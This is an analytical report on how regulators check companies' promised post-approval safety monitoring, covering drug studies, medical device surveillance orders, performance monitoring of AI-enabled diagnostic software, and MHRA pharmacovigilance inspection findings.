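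Vora, Artime and colleagues (2018), in *A review of studies evaluating the effectiveness of risk minimisation measures*, found 19 evaluations of precautions with a report or summary in the EU's public register. The studies used 42 measures of effectiveness, and the review counted 21 of these as successful. Vora and colleagues, several of whom worked for the drug company Bayer, counted a measure as successful if the study's report concluded that it was. Most of the studies, like the protocols Almas examined, had set no threshold for success in advance. When a measure missed its threshold, they recorded it as "inconclusive", and their scheme had no category for failure.

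The individual studies vary a lot. One study counted as a success was a survey of 32 Danish family doctors about new safety precautions for an acne drug. Another survey covered 332 specialists in ten countries, including 191 in Spain and two in Austria, who had received a checklist, a brochure and patient cards about the risks of the antifungal drug voriconazole. All four of its measures were inconclusive.

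American REMS programmes, some of which restrict who may prescribe or receive a drug, have had similar problems. In 2013 the inspector general of the US health department examined 49 of them and reported that the FDA considered only seven to have met all their goals. Companies had to submit assessments on fixed dates, but nearly half of these lacked information that the FDA had asked for, and the agency had no reliable way of judging whether the programmes made patients safer.

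The programme for fast-acting fentanyl shows why surveys of doctors' knowledge are a weak test even of a strict REMS. These products are for cancer patients who already take strong opioids, and they can kill people who don't. Rollman and colleagues, in a 2019 article in JAMA, found that most surveyed doctors knew this. But insurance claims indicated that a substantial share of the patients who received the drugs were not used to opioids.

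### Deadlines that are too generous

None of the punctuality figures measure whether the deadline itself was reasonable. The regulator agrees to the deadline, usually at approval, so a bad one is a failure of the review.

The clearest example is Aduhelm, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. The FDA approved it in 2021 under its accelerated approval programme, which allows a drug onto the market because it improves a measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. Aduhelm qualified because it reduced amyloid plaques, which are deposits of protein in the brain. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients do better. This trial mainly tests benefit, but the company promises to run it, as it would a safety study.

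The FDA gave Biogen nine years to complete the study. Jerry Avorn, a professor of medicine at Harvard, told CenterWatch that this was "unconscionable" and pointed out that the study would not appear as delayed for many years. He thought the FDA's timelines were often too permissive, and added that figures on timeliness don't measure how rigorous or relevant the studies are.

In January 2024, before the trial's deadline, Biogen announced that it would stop selling Aduhelm and end the trial. Under the FDA's definitions, the agency can release a company from a requirement once the company has formally withdrawn the drug's application, so a requirement with a nine-year deadline can drop out of the statistics without ever having been late.

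At the end of fiscal 2024, 94 of the 113 open requirements for accelerated approvals (83%) were on schedule, a higher share than for safety studies or studies in children, according to the FDA. Companies may take these trials more seriously because they can lose the approval, but the deadlines may also be easier, so the high percentage is hard to interpret.

A reviewer can test a deadline with simple arithmetic. Suppose a trial needs 1,500 patients, the company expects to recruit 60 a month, and each patient takes part for 18 months. Recruitment takes 25 months. With six months to set up the trial and six to analyse it, the total is 55 months, or a little over four and a half years. If the company asks for nine years, it should have to explain which of those numbers is wrong. Published statistics could also reveal overlong deadlines if they included the time from approval to an answer alongside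 the share of studies on schedule.

Some of the time a required study takes often passes before it has a protocol. According to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, researchers who examined the timeliness of required studies for 110 new drugs suggested shortening the gap between approval and protocol submission. The regulator could close much of that gap by asking for the protocol before approval.

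### Requiring the trial to start first

In 2022 Patrizia Cavazzoni, who then led the FDA's drug centre, asked Congress for help because the FDA could not ensure that a confirmatory trial was running, or even that the company had chosen sites and had a protocol ready, by the time it granted accelerated approval. In December 2022 Congress gave the agency the power to require that the trial be under way before approval, or within a set time afterwards. Companies must now report progress about every six months instead of once a year, and the FDA has a faster procedure for withdrawing approval.

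The change lets a reviewer see part of the plan carried out before approval. Previously, the company could offer a protocol and a date. Now the FDA can ask how many sites are open and how many patients have enrolled, and withhold approval until it is satisfied. But the power is discretionary, so its effect depends on how often the FDA uses it and what the agency accepts as "under way", since a trial that has enrolled one patient may still be years from an answer.

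FDA cancer specialists have reported that answers came sooner when the confirmatory trial was already running at approval. Some of that difference arises simply because those trials started earlier. If two identical trials each take five years, and one starts two years before approval and the other a year after, their results arrive three and six years after approval, although neither company worked faster. Patients still benefit from the earlier answer, because they spend three fewer years using a drug that may not work. But if the first trial was running at approval because the FDA had delayed the approval, other patients waited longer for a drug that may have been effective.

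The companies that start early probably also differ from the others. They may have more money, more confidence in the drug, or a more common disease to treat, which makes it easier to find patients. Any of these would speed up a trial whenever it began. The FDA may also be more willing to let a company start late if the disease is rare, which would leave the slowest trials in the late group.

One good reason to expect a real effect from starting early is that patients have less incentive to join a trial that might give them a placebo once they can get the drug from their doctor. A trial avoids this problem only if it finishes recruiting before approval. The comparison should therefore be made within the same disease, account for how many patients had enrolled by approval, and count time from the company's application so that any delay to approval is included.

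## Monitoring plans for medical devices, including devices that use AI

The FDA can order two kinds of safety study for a medical device. It can make a post-approval study a condition of approving a high-risk device, so the company has to accept the study before it can sell the device. It can also order a surveillance study under section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, usually after the device is on the market. If companies work harder on studies they accept before approval, post-approval studies should go better than section 522 studies.

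### Studies set at approval and studies ordered later

The two groups differed greatly in February 2015, according to the US Government Accountability Office's report *FDA Ordered Postmarket Studies to Better Understand Safety Issues* (2015).

| Status in February 2015 | Post-approval studies | Section 522 studies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | 62 (20%) | 8 (2%) |
| Ongoing and on schedule | 182 (58%) | 21 (5%) |
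| Ongoing but delayed | 43 (14%) | 19 (5%) |
| Inactive | 26 (8%) | 344 (88%) |
| Total ordered | 313 | 392 |

In the table, studies set at approval were about ten times as likely to be complete as section 522 studies. Another 72% of the studies set at approval were still going, whereas nearly nine in ten section 522 studies had stopped or never begun. But the table is a poor test of the effect of timing, for several reasons.

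The "inactive" label includes some studies that companies didn't need to run separately. The FDA issues an order for each device model, and a company can ask to combine several. In GAO's example, a company with 22 orders for 22 hip implant models runs one study, and the other 21 orders count as inactive. Companies had merged 108 of the 344 inactive studies into 13 others. If all 13 were ongoing or complete, ongoing or completed studies covered 156 of the 392 orders, or 40%, rather than the 12% that the table implies. For another 12 inactive studies, the company had satisfied the FDA with already public data.

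The two groups of studies also cover different devices. Of the post-approval studies, 94% were for devices that went through premarket approval, the FDA's stricter route, in which the company must supply evidence that the device is safe and effective. About 94% of the section 522 studies were for devices that went through the lighter 510(k) route, in which the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA cannot order a post-approval study for a 510(k) device. In 2014 it cleared more than 2,500 devices through the 510(k) route and approved about 25 through premarket approval, so for most devices it reviews, a section 522 order is its only way to require a study.

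Two safety concerns led to 73% of the 392 studies ordered under section 522. In 2011 the FDA ordered 176 studies of orthopaedic devices after concerns that metal-on-metal hip implants were shedding particles that damaged bone and tissue. On a single day in January 2012 it ordered 109 studies of surgical mesh, which had caused severe pain in some women. The overall results therefore mainly reflect these two groups of products, and studies prompted by a different concern might have gone differently.

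Some companies stopped selling the device. GAO put 129 of the inactive studies in a catch-all category that included studies of devices no longer on sale, but it didn't count these cases or record the companies' reasons. Some companies probably decided that a product with falling sales wasn't worth the cost of a study. Lawsuits could also have led companies to stop selling a device without an FDA order.

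Withdrawing a device protects future patients, perhaps better than a study would, so it is odd to count a withdrawal as a failure. But it doesn't help people who already have the implant, who still need to know how often it fails after ten years. The FDA told GAO that a company would have to do the study if it started selling the device again, but until then the question remains unanswered.

The 20% completion rate for post-approval studies is hard to interpret too, because many of the studies had been ordered recently. By GAO's yearly counts, the FDA had ordered 152 of the 313 since the start of 2012, and completed studies had taken three years on average. Some studies required too many years of follow-up to have finished. Since 2008 the FDA has required makers of new leads for implanted defibrillators, the wires that carry the shock to the heart, to follow at least 1,000 patients for five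 years. One study of breast implants was to last ten years.

A fairer comparison excludes inactive and completed studies. Of the ongoing studies, 19% of the post-approval ones and 48% of the section 522 ones were late. The gap fits the idea that companies are slower once they have regulatory permission to sell. But only 40 section 522 studies were ongoing, so their underlying rate of lateness could be anywhere from about a third to nearly two thirds. The two groups of studies also cover different devices.

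GAO's figures also suggest that early review helps get plans for post-approval studies written but does not ensure that enough patients enrol. The FDA recommends that a company include its study plan in its application, so that it and the agency can develop the study during the device's review. Of the 43 delayed post-approval studies, only three lacked an approved plan six months after approval. The other 40 had begun and then fallen behind. FDA officials blamed slow enrolment and suggested that companies hire a recruiter or cut the device's price.

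### Nine years before an order

*A Comprehensive Analysis of Postmarket Surveillance Study Orders* (Iwaishi and Iwasaki, 2020) examined the FDA's database of section 522 orders as it stood in April 2017 and found little improvement. The database listed 394 studies, almost the same number as GAO had counted two years earlier, so the FDA had probably ordered few new ones. Companies had completed 15 (3.8%), and another 41 were active. Only one study had led to a recommendation to change the device's labelling.

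For drugs, 53% of the completed safety requirements that Choi and colleagues examined led to a label change. The device figure of one in 15 is much lower, but 15 studies are too few for a firm comparison, and counting label changes misses the devices that disappeared. Iwaishi and Iwasaki concluded that the orders had weeded out many of the devices but produced little clinical data.

In the same study, orders for 510(k) devices came an average of 3,320 days, or about nine years, after first clearance. The longest gap for any device was 13,186 days, or about 36 years. If surgeons implant a device in 5,000 patients a year, about 45,000 people will have it by the time of an average order, and another 15,000 will receive it if the ordered study takes three years.

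The nine-year average shows how long patients can go without a study when the regulator waits for a signal. It doesn't measure how slowly the FDA reacted, because it counts from clearance, and for some of that time nobody may have had a reason to worry. The average also covers only devices that eventually received an order, and the hip and mesh batches dominate it. The FDA didn't always have to wait, since the law also allows it to issue a section 522 order at clearance.

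Anyone can now follow individual studies in FDA's online databases. The agency updates one for each type of study every Sunday, according to *522 Postmarket Surveillance Studies Program* and *Post-Approval Studies Program*. The databases describe each study and show its status, whether the company's reports have arrived, and interim or final results. Readers must count the entries to get an up-to-date completion rate, and some entries still carry status labels from an earlier policy, which makes comparisons over time harder.

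The databases are better for checking how a post-approval study is carried out than how it was designed. An outsider who wants to read the full protocol has to ask the company or file a freedom of information request.

### Private reviewers in the EU

In the EU, a private organisation usually reviews a device maker's surveillance plan. The Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires every maker to keep a technical file that includes the plan. Makers of most low-risk devices can declare for themselves that they comply. Makers of riskier devices need a certificate from a notified body, a private organisation that an EU country has designated to assess device makers. The maker chooses and pays the notified body.

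Under the regulation, the plan must explain how the maker will collect and analyse complaints, incidents, published research and information about similar devices. It must name indicators and threshold values for deciding when to reassess the balance of benefits and risks. It must also include a plan for clinical follow-up, meaning the continued collection of data on patients, or justify not having one. The threshold values matter because they set in advance which findings will prompt a response. Many of the drug protocols that Almas examined did not do this.

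The notified body reviews riskier devices more closely. It assesses the technical file, including the surveillance plan, of every device in the highest class, but may assess only a sample of the files for medium-risk devices. After certification, makers of all but the lowest-risk devices must produce regular safety reports, and the notified body audits them.

On paper, the EU system covers far more devices than the US system, because a plan is a normal part of the file and doesn't depend on a regulator's order. It is less clear how much monitoring these plans produce. *The lucent yet opaque challenge of regulating artificial intelligence in radiology* notes that the depth of clinical follow-up only has to be proportionate to a device's purpose and risks. It found that, for the most part, nobody was systematically assessing how AI devices in radiology performed over time. *Real-world post-deployment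 performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*, which evaluated software for assessing skin lesions, called the surveillance duties for AI devices unspecific and noted that makers disclose little about how they meet them. Outsiders can therefore hardly calculate even crude completion rates for EU plans, though such rates are available for American studies.

### Changes the maker plans and changes it doesn't

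Most AI-enabled medical devices are programs that help doctors interpret data such as scans. They pose two problems for monitoring that a hip implant doesn't. The maker may want to change the software every few months, and the software may become less accurate even if the maker doesn't change it.

To address the first problem, the FDA uses a predetermined change control plan, which it reviews as part of the application. The plan describes what the maker will modify and how it will assess the modifications, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. The FDA gives its recommendations for these plans in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that once the FDA has agreed to a plan, the maker can release the updates it covers without a new application for each one.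 A change outside the plan may still need a new application.

Suppose a company sells software that looks for tumours in lung scans and expects to retrain it as it gathers more images. Its change plan might state that each new version must find at least 90% of the tumours in a fixed set of test scans, with no more false alarms than before. If a version fails, the company doesn't release it. The regulator has reviewed the rule in advance, and an inspector can later compare the test records with the versions on sale.

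A change plan also gives the company a reason to cooperate, because a good one lets the company update its product faster. Most monitoring plans lack this incentive, since even a good one mostly brings the company more work, and possibly bad news about its product.

A change plan doesn't cover the second problem, because the decline in the software's performance is unplanned. Its accuracy can drop when a hospital replaces its scanner or starts to treat a different mix of patients. *The lucent yet opaque challenge* gives the example of a hospital switching to MRI machines with a stronger magnet, which changes the images even though the software is the same as when the FDA cleared it.

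The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, published in January 2025, covers risk management throughout a device's life and asks makers to include a performance monitoring plan when they apply. The draft is labeled "Not for implementation" and contains only non-binding recommendations. Even a final version would not be legally enforceable by itself, since FDA guidance describes the agency's current thinking and creates no duties.

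The FDA had not finalised the draft by October 2026, but it had made doing so one of its top priorities for the following 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). A year earlier, the draft was on a list of documents that the agency would finish only if resources allowed, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive. The higher priority doesn't guarantee that the FDA will finish it, since the same article reported that the agency had abandoned four documents from the previous year's top list.

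### How many AI devices have a plan

Only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the FDA include a plan for surveillance after release, according to Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*. They take this figure, which is often cited as evidence that monitoring is inadequate, from a 2024 review by Muralidharan and colleagues in npj Digital Medicine.

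The 9% probably understates how many makers had a plan. Judging by its title, the review was about gaps in reporting, and a company can have a plan in its confidential files that no public document mentions. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covered every AI-enabled device that the FDA cleared from September 1995 to July 2023 and found that many public summaries omitted even the design of the study behind the clearance. So the 9% is better evidence of gaps in public documents than of missing plans. It also doesn't measure whether the makers with reported plans carried them out.

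The same article found reported adverse events for 5.2% of the AI devices and recalls for 5.8%, both lower than the rates for other devices on the 510(k) route. The AI devices may be safer, since a program that reads scans can't break inside a patient. But incident reports are a weak way to detect the harm such a program is most likely to do. If it misses a tumour, the patient has cancer either way, and the doctor may never learn that a better program would have found it months earlier. Heart attacks caused by Vioxx were hard to detect from incident reports for a similar reason, because people also have heart attacks without taking the drug.

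The American Hospital Association complained to the FDA that the reporting form has categories for malfunction, injury and death but none for risks specific to AI (RAPS, *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*). A gradual loss of accuracy doesn't fit any of these categories well.

### What it takes to notice a decline

Dolin and colleagues propose that makers treat monitoring as a statistical test with error rates they set in advance. Let M₀ be the software's performance at the start, M₁ its performance later, and τ the largest fall that is clinically acceptable. The test raises an alarm when the data would be unlikely if M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ. A separate test checks whether the incoming data, such as the patients' ages or the look of the scans, have changed. The second test takes less work because nobody has to establish the right answer for each patient,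 but a change in the data doesn't always make the software perform worse.

The first test can need a surprising amount of data. Suppose the lung program found 90% of tumours at approval and now finds 85%. The company wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. To keep the sum simple, take the 90% as exact and set τ at zero, so that any fall counts. The number of confirmed tumours it needs is

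n = [(1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.84 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) / 0.05]² ≈ 250

where 1.645 comes from the false alarm rate and 0.84 from the chance of detection. If one scan in 100 shows a tumour, 250 tumours means 25,000 scans. The company also has to find the tumours that its own program missed, which means following up patients whom the program had cleared.

A hospital that does 10,000 scans a year would need two and a half years to collect that many. Fifty such hospitals pooling their scans would need less than three weeks, plus the time for follow-up. But pooling can hide a local problem. If the program's detection rate dropped to 60% at one of the 50 hospitals after it bought a new scanner, the overall rate would fall only from 90% to 89.4%. Dolin and colleagues warn that an overall rate can hide problems in subgroups of patients in the same way. They list the shortage of confirmed answers as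 an unsolved problem. Their method covers software that predicts or diagnoses, and they leave generative AI, which produces text or images, for later work.

A reviewer could check most of this before the device goes on sale. The plan should give the value of τ, the number of confirmed cases, where they will come from and how the company will look at individual hospitals. If the company says it will detect a five-point fall within six months using two hospitals with 10,000 scans a year each, the reviewer can tell from arithmetic alone that it can't.

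### Who should do the monitoring

In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in use (Crowell & Moring, *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*). The FDA received more than 100 comments. Judging from MedTech Dive's account, they divided largely according to who would have to do the work.

Device makers opposed a general duty to monitor. AdvaMed, their largest American trade group, argued that the FDA's quality management rules already provide strong surveillance mechanisms, and that no single approach suits every AI device. According to RAPS, the Medical Device Manufacturers Association listed the relevant duties, including gathering feedback, handling complaints and correcting faulty products. Olympus, which makes endoscopes, added that companies already collect device logs and complaints.

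Makers already have these duties, so a second set of rules that repeated them would be wasteful. But complaints depend on somebody noticing a fault. Device logs could help find faults that nobody notices, but they usually record what the program concluded, not whether it was right. Neither duty requires a maker to estimate how many tumours its program now misses.

The Medical Device Manufacturers Association also suggested that "locked" models, which don't change by themselves after release, may be less risky and need no monitoring. This is the weakest part of the industry case. Locking a model stops it from altering itself, but its performance can still decline for other reasons. The program in the MRI example could lose accuracy even if it were locked.

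Hospitals, surgeons and patients wanted more monitoring. The American Hospital Association asked the FDA to require more monitoring from makers of riskier devices, ranging from periodic retesting to continuous surveillance. It pointed out that many hospitals, especially small rural ones, have no staff to do this themselves. The American College of Surgeons also thought vendors should do the monitoring. Patients asked companies to disclose when they update their models, and asked for measures of burdens such as extra appointments and delayed care.

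Most of these comments were about a duty to monitor, rather than a duty to show the regulator a plan first. The FDA's own draft comes closest to asking for plans at submission. The best reason to ask for them then is that some of the groundwork is hard to do later. The company must keep its original test results as a baseline, and it needs agreements with hospitals to get confirmed diagnoses. It can also decide how much decline in performance is acceptable before it knows how far performance has fallen. But the FDA had authorised more than 1,240 AI devices by the time of the comments, most of them within about three years. Reviewing a detailed plan for each would take staff it may not have, and the effort may not be justified for low-risk programs.

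### Targeted checks after deployment

The Paragon Health Institute, an American health policy think tank, has proposed monitoring only a small group of AI devices, those that are unpredictable and pose a medium or high risk to patients (Coleman and Pencina, 2025, *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*). A device counts as unpredictable if it may give different outputs for identical inputs, whether the inputs are entered in quick succession or a long time apart. Existing safety rules would cover other AI devices.

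Under one proposal, the type of check would depend on where a device's unpredictability comes from. If the device's basic programming is stable but its outputs may adapt as it analyses new data, the test the maker used for its FDA application would be repeated, at longer intervals for devices that kept passing. If the unpredictability is built into the program, hospitals' electronic record systems would record errors, malfunctions and signs of decline. Hospitals with the same device would pool their summary results in a shared registry, which would alert the FDA, the maker and the other hospitals to problems.

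Paragon does not rely on section 522 because the FDA has described its authority as limited and its resources as too small for a large expansion. By law, the FDA can order surveillance of a device only if a failure would probably have serious consequences for health, or if the device is an implant, life-support equipment used at home, or something many children will use. The FDA can normally require no more than 36 months of surveillance, but a program's performance can start to decline in its fourth year.

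The registry would address the shortage of data, and comparing hospitals would help find local problems that an average hides. Reusing the original test takes little work and spares hospitals from sharing patient data. But a locked program always gives the same answers to the same scans, so it would keep passing that test even in a hospital where a new scanner had made it unreliable. Such a program would probably never undergo the test anyway, because Paragon's definition of unpredictability excludes it. Coleman and Pencina allow for further tests with hospitals' own data, and making those standard would fix part of the problem.

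The proposal is also voluntary. Coleman and Pencina expect makers to join to avoid injuries, lawsuits and damage to their reputation. But fear of lawsuits could also keep makers out, since a registry of a product's errors would help people who sue over it. Makers whose products have the most problems have the least reason to join, and a registry without them could make AI devices look safer than they are.

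The registry would mostly do the monitoring itself, and no public authority would check whether a company had kept its promises, although the paper calls this method an inspection. The method is therefore compatible with reviewing monitoring plans before approval. A maker could name the registry in its application, and the FDA could ask how many hospitals had joined.

### Trading review for monitoring

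In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. One idea in the paper is to accept greater uncertainty at approval in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards, according to Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*. The monitoring could include regular benchmark tests and having clinicians review a sample of outputs. The FDA stressed on its page for the paper that it was neither guidance nor a change of policy.

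The idea fits the direction the FDA's leadership had announced. In January 2026 Commissioner Makary promised a more "deregulatory" AI framework and emphasised monitoring after release, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" On Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Industry's first reactions were cautious. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supported grading devices by how independently they act and how much harm an error would do, but warned that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access.

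Generative AI makes medical devices harder to monitor. Many devices that use it are likely to run on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another company trains and can change. The device maker may have to monitor that model as well as its own product, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). A plan that covers only the maker's own updates would miss changes the other company makes to the foundation model.

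Lenz, a specialist in device regulation, doubted that the FDA would accept less certainty before approval in exchange for data afterward. The agency had offered this trade in earlier guidance, but in her experience it had been reluctant to follow through. She also thought that the monitoring ideas might require new legal powers.

The record of section 522 orders supports the same reluctance. If the FDA approves a device with less evidence and the monitoring then doesn't happen, patients bear the extra risk and nobody learns from it. GAO described this tradeoff in 2015, when the FDA was already weighing earlier access to devices against the risk that the promised data would arrive late.

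The trade would be safer if the monitoring had to be running before release. Congress now lets the FDA require this for some confirmatory drug trials. The discussion paper includes an option that could serve this purpose, shadow deployment, in which a hospital runs the program on real patients' data without using its output in their care. The FDA is interested in whether the program performs well. While the FDA can still refuse approval, a shadow period would also show whether the hospital can send the maker confirmed diagnoses and how long they take to arrive.

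## How inspections work, what they find and whether they improve safety

When a regulator approves a product on the company's promise to monitor its safety, someone has to check later that the company does so. The UK drug regulator, the MHRA, has inspected companies' drug safety systems since 2003. It publishes its inspection procedure and, for most years, a count of its inspectors' findings.

### From the choice of company to the penalty

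The MHRA schedules inspections by risk, using criteria largely from EU guidance. The European Medicines Agency's criteria include a poor record at earlier inspections, drugs that need extra safety studies or precautions, large sales, recent mergers, changes to the safety database and the use of contractors. Companies that inspectors have never visited also get higher priority. A whistleblower, another department or a foreign regulator can prompt an inspection outside the schedule.

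Most companies know in advance that inspectors are coming, according to the MHRA's industry guidance, *Good pharmacovigilance practice (GPvP)*. Inspectors may give little or no notice when they are following up a tip. UK law also lets them enter premises unannounced at any reasonable time, though they rarely do.

Before the inspection, the company sends a master file that describes its monitoring system, and the inspectors ask for documents such as procedures, minutes of safety meetings and contracts. One to four inspectors then spend two to five days on site or online. They interview the people who process adverse event reports and manage safety studies, and they search the safety database or have the company demonstrate it. If they suspect serious failings, they can change the focus of the inspection.

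The inspectors grade each deficiency as critical, major or minor. A critical deficiency harms patients' rights, safety or wellbeing, poses a potential risk to public health, or seriously violates the law. A major one "could potentially" do harm or pose a risk, or violates the law less seriously. A minor one isn't expected to affect patients. A potential risk is hard to distinguish from something that could potentially pose a risk, so two inspectors might grade the same deficiency differently.

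The company receives a report within 25 working days of the closing meeting, or of the last document if that arrives later. It then has 25 working days to explain the cause of each failing, assess its impact and propose corrections with due dates. *EMA explains new pharmacovigilance inspection follow-up procedures* (Mezher, 2020) gives the usual EU deadline as 30 working days. The MHRA closes the inspection once it has agreed the corrections with the company, even if the company has not yet made them. Inspectors will probably return within 12 to 18 months if there was a critical finding; otherwise the next visit has no set date.

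Ahmad reports in *A Deeper Dive into the MHRA Good Pharmacovigilance Practice (GPvP) Inspection Metrics* that the MHRA has also tried replacing some return visits with remote document reviews. This saves time for both sides and suits problems such as a missing procedure, but it is less suitable for failings at a clinic, where the evidence may be in patients' records.

If a company's failings are serious, the lead inspector's colleagues can refer it to an internal group that advises on enforcement. This group has most often recommended an early re-inspection. MHRA reports adequate progress in most of those cases, but gives no numbers. Infringement notices are a formal measure for serious or persistent failings, and MHRA lists only one, issued to Omega Pharma in October 2013. EU guidance allows much harsher measures, including fines, suspension of a drug's authorisation and referral for prosecution.

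In one of the more serious cases, MHRA inspectors in 2012 found data on 80,000 adverse events that the drug company Roche had not properly reported, 15,161 of them involving deaths, according to European Biotechnology's *Roche does not have to pay US$685m fine*. The drug may not have caused these deaths, but someone has to assess each report to find out.

The EMA began an inquiry in October 2012, the first procedure under an EU law that allows fines for such failures. According to EMA's *European Commission closes infringement procedure against Roche*, the agency finished its investigation of 19 Roche medicines in April 2014, the Commission returned the file for further inquiry in July 2015, and the agency sent an updated report a year later. The Commission announced in *Pharma investigations* (2017) that it had closed the case without penalty in December 2017 because it was satisfied with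 Roche's remedial work. The inspection therefore led Roche to repair its system, but the company waited more than five years to learn whether it would be fined.

### Inside a safety study

In the year to March 2020, MHRA inspectors visited a site taking part in a company's observational safety study. EU regulators had approved the protocol. MHRA's *Pharmacovigilance Inspection Metrics Report* for that year does not name the company or the drug but describes the breaches in some detail.

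The study was meant to follow patients for six months after their last dose and then over a longer period. In both periods, the site failed to collect information on the outcomes the study was about. Some entries in the study database were inaccurate or incomplete. Patients' health records contained adverse events that staff had not copied onto the study's forms, and nobody had documented whether those events were serious or whether the drug might have caused them. Without that assessment, the company couldn't tell whether an event met the protocol's criteria for inclusion in the results.

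The site had also reported some serious adverse events to the company late. It had no record of who had checked that patients were eligible for the study, or when, and it lacked signed consent forms for three patients. The inspectors concluded that there was no assurance the site's data could contribute meaningfully to the study, and graded the finding as critical.

The missing outcomes affect the study's result most, because they can make a drug look safer than it is. Suppose a site treats 100 patients, and four suffer the harm during treatment and six more during follow-up. If the site records only the first four, the estimated risk will be 4% instead of 10%. Protocol review couldn't have caught this, since the approved protocol did require the follow-up. A table of study milestones wouldn't have shown it either, because a site can recruit patients and submit forms on time but leave the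 important boxes empty.

The MHRA described only one site, so the other sites may have done better. But inspectors found similar problems two years later. In 2021–22 they visited six sites across four observational safety studies and made critical findings in two of the studies, according to the MHRA's *Pharmacovigilance Inspection Metrics Report* (2023).

In one of these studies, the site had not used a data collection tool that the protocol required, and the company had not tracked whether any UK site was using it. The site's records also contained outcomes that were missing from the study database. The company had already sent an interim report to the PRAC, the EU's drug safety committee, and the authorities had decided to end the study based on that report. The report's finding was unreliable, and the report did not make clear the problem with the tool or the resulting limits of the data.

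In the other study, staff had left a number of serious adverse events out of the database. The company had visited its sites only to open and close the study, and its training had not made clear where in the medical records to look. It had already submitted the final report to regulators. An inspection halfway through a study is more useful than one after the final report, because examinations that never took place can't be recovered later, although inspectors can still find missed events in old medical records.

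Inspectors also find cases where regulators have acted on a risk but the action hasn't reached patients. Three of the five critical findings in 2019–20 were about companies that were still packing out-of-date leaflets with their drugs more than six months after the MHRA approved new safety information. Another company had sold a drug for over two years without fully introducing the educational materials meant to prevent overdoses. Inspectors had already made a critical finding about those materials at an earlier visit.

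The MHRA sometimes inspects a product's safety precautions before it goes on sale. In 2021–22 it inspected a company that planned to launch a drug with controlled distribution and a pregnancy prevention programme, based on the system for a related drug it already sold. The inspectors found that the company was breaking the existing system's rules because it had too few staff, and that it had no procedures for the extra work the new drug would bring. A reviewer who saw only the plan for the new drug might have approved it without knowing how the company was running the existing system.

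### Why findings per inspection are not a rate of non-compliance

MHRA (2015) reported 27 critical findings from 48 inspections in 2014–15. MHRA's *Pharmacovigilance Inspection Metrics Report* for 2016–17 reported six from 37 inspections. The latest report on the agency's list, *Pharmacovigilance inspection metrics, 2009 to present*, covers 2021–22, when 32 inspections produced six critical findings. Ahmad, a consultant, gives figures for 2022–23 from an MHRA symposium.

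| Period | Inspections | Triggered by a specific concern or an earlier critical finding | Critical findings | Critical findings per inspection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2013–14 | 56 | 12 | 19 | 0.34 |
| 2014–15 | 48 | At most 13 | 27 | 0.56 |
| 2015–16 | 35 | 19 | 11 | 0.31 |
| 2016–17 | 37 | 9 | 6 | 0.16 |
| 2019–20 | 22 | 6 | 5 | 0.23 |
| 2021–22 | 32 | 14 | 6 | 0.19 |
| 2022–23 | 17 | No exact figure | 4 | 0.24 |

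Inspectors don't choose companies at random, so their findings don't show that 56% of all companies had a critical failing in 2014–15 and 16% two years later. Suppose 100 companies sell drugs and ten of them have a critical failing. Inspectors who pick 20 companies at random will find two of the ten on average, or 0.1 critical findings per inspection. If they follow good tips instead, they might find eight, or 0.4 per inspection, even though the industry is the same.

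The 2021–22 figures show how the way inspections are selected affects the number of critical findings. The 14 triggered inspections produced four critical findings and the 18 routine ones produced two. Five of the triggered inspections followed up an earlier critical finding, and two of those five produced another. One persistent failing can therefore appear in the figures for several years.

The MHRA suggested that critical findings might have fallen in 2016–17 because companies had fixed old problems, compliance had improved in general, or a larger share of inspections were routine. The share of routine inspections did rise from 2015–16, when 19 of the 35 inspections were triggered by a concern or an earlier critical finding. But this can't explain why critical findings per inspection fell by more than two thirds between 2014–15 and 2016–17, because at most 27% of inspections were triggered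 in 2014–15, compared with 24% in 2016–17.

In 2016–17, critical findings nearly halved, while major findings rose by about 60%. Companies may have improved, but the rise in major findings could also mean that inspectors graded as major some failings they would earlier have called critical. The way inspectors group failings also affects the counts, because a single finding can contain many separate breaches of the law.

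Since 2020–21 the MHRA has run narrower inspections, each focused on one area, such as routine monitoring, warnings, extra precautions or safety studies. An inspector who looks only at leaflets will miss a failing in the safety database, so findings per inspection can fall even if no company has improved.

The MHRA counted 94 critical findings from April 2012 to March 2020. It gave the same total for the period to March 2022, although inspectors made six critical findings in the last year of that period. Either one of the totals is wrong or the agency reclassified some findings.

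Similar caution applies to the EU figures. EMA's *Annual report of the Pharmacovigilance Inspectors' Working Group for 2024* (2025) lists no critical findings, 29 major ones and 58 minor ones from ten inspections that the agency's main medicines committee requested in 2024. It does not include findings from another 49 inspections that national authorities made under the same programme.

A regulator could estimate how common critical failings are by choosing companies at random and giving them all the same inspection. If it inspected 40 and found no critical failings, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of companies with such failings would be about 3/40, or 7.5%, by the rule of three. The regulator would, however, make fewer visits to the companies it was most worried about.

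The yearly figures are better evidence that inspectors find real problems. In 2014–15, some companies had persistently failed to look for new side effects in their data. According to MHRA, when these companies finally did the work, they found new risks and updated the information for doctors and patients. The inspections led directly to safety warnings, though the agency did not count these cases or estimate how many patients the delay had harmed.

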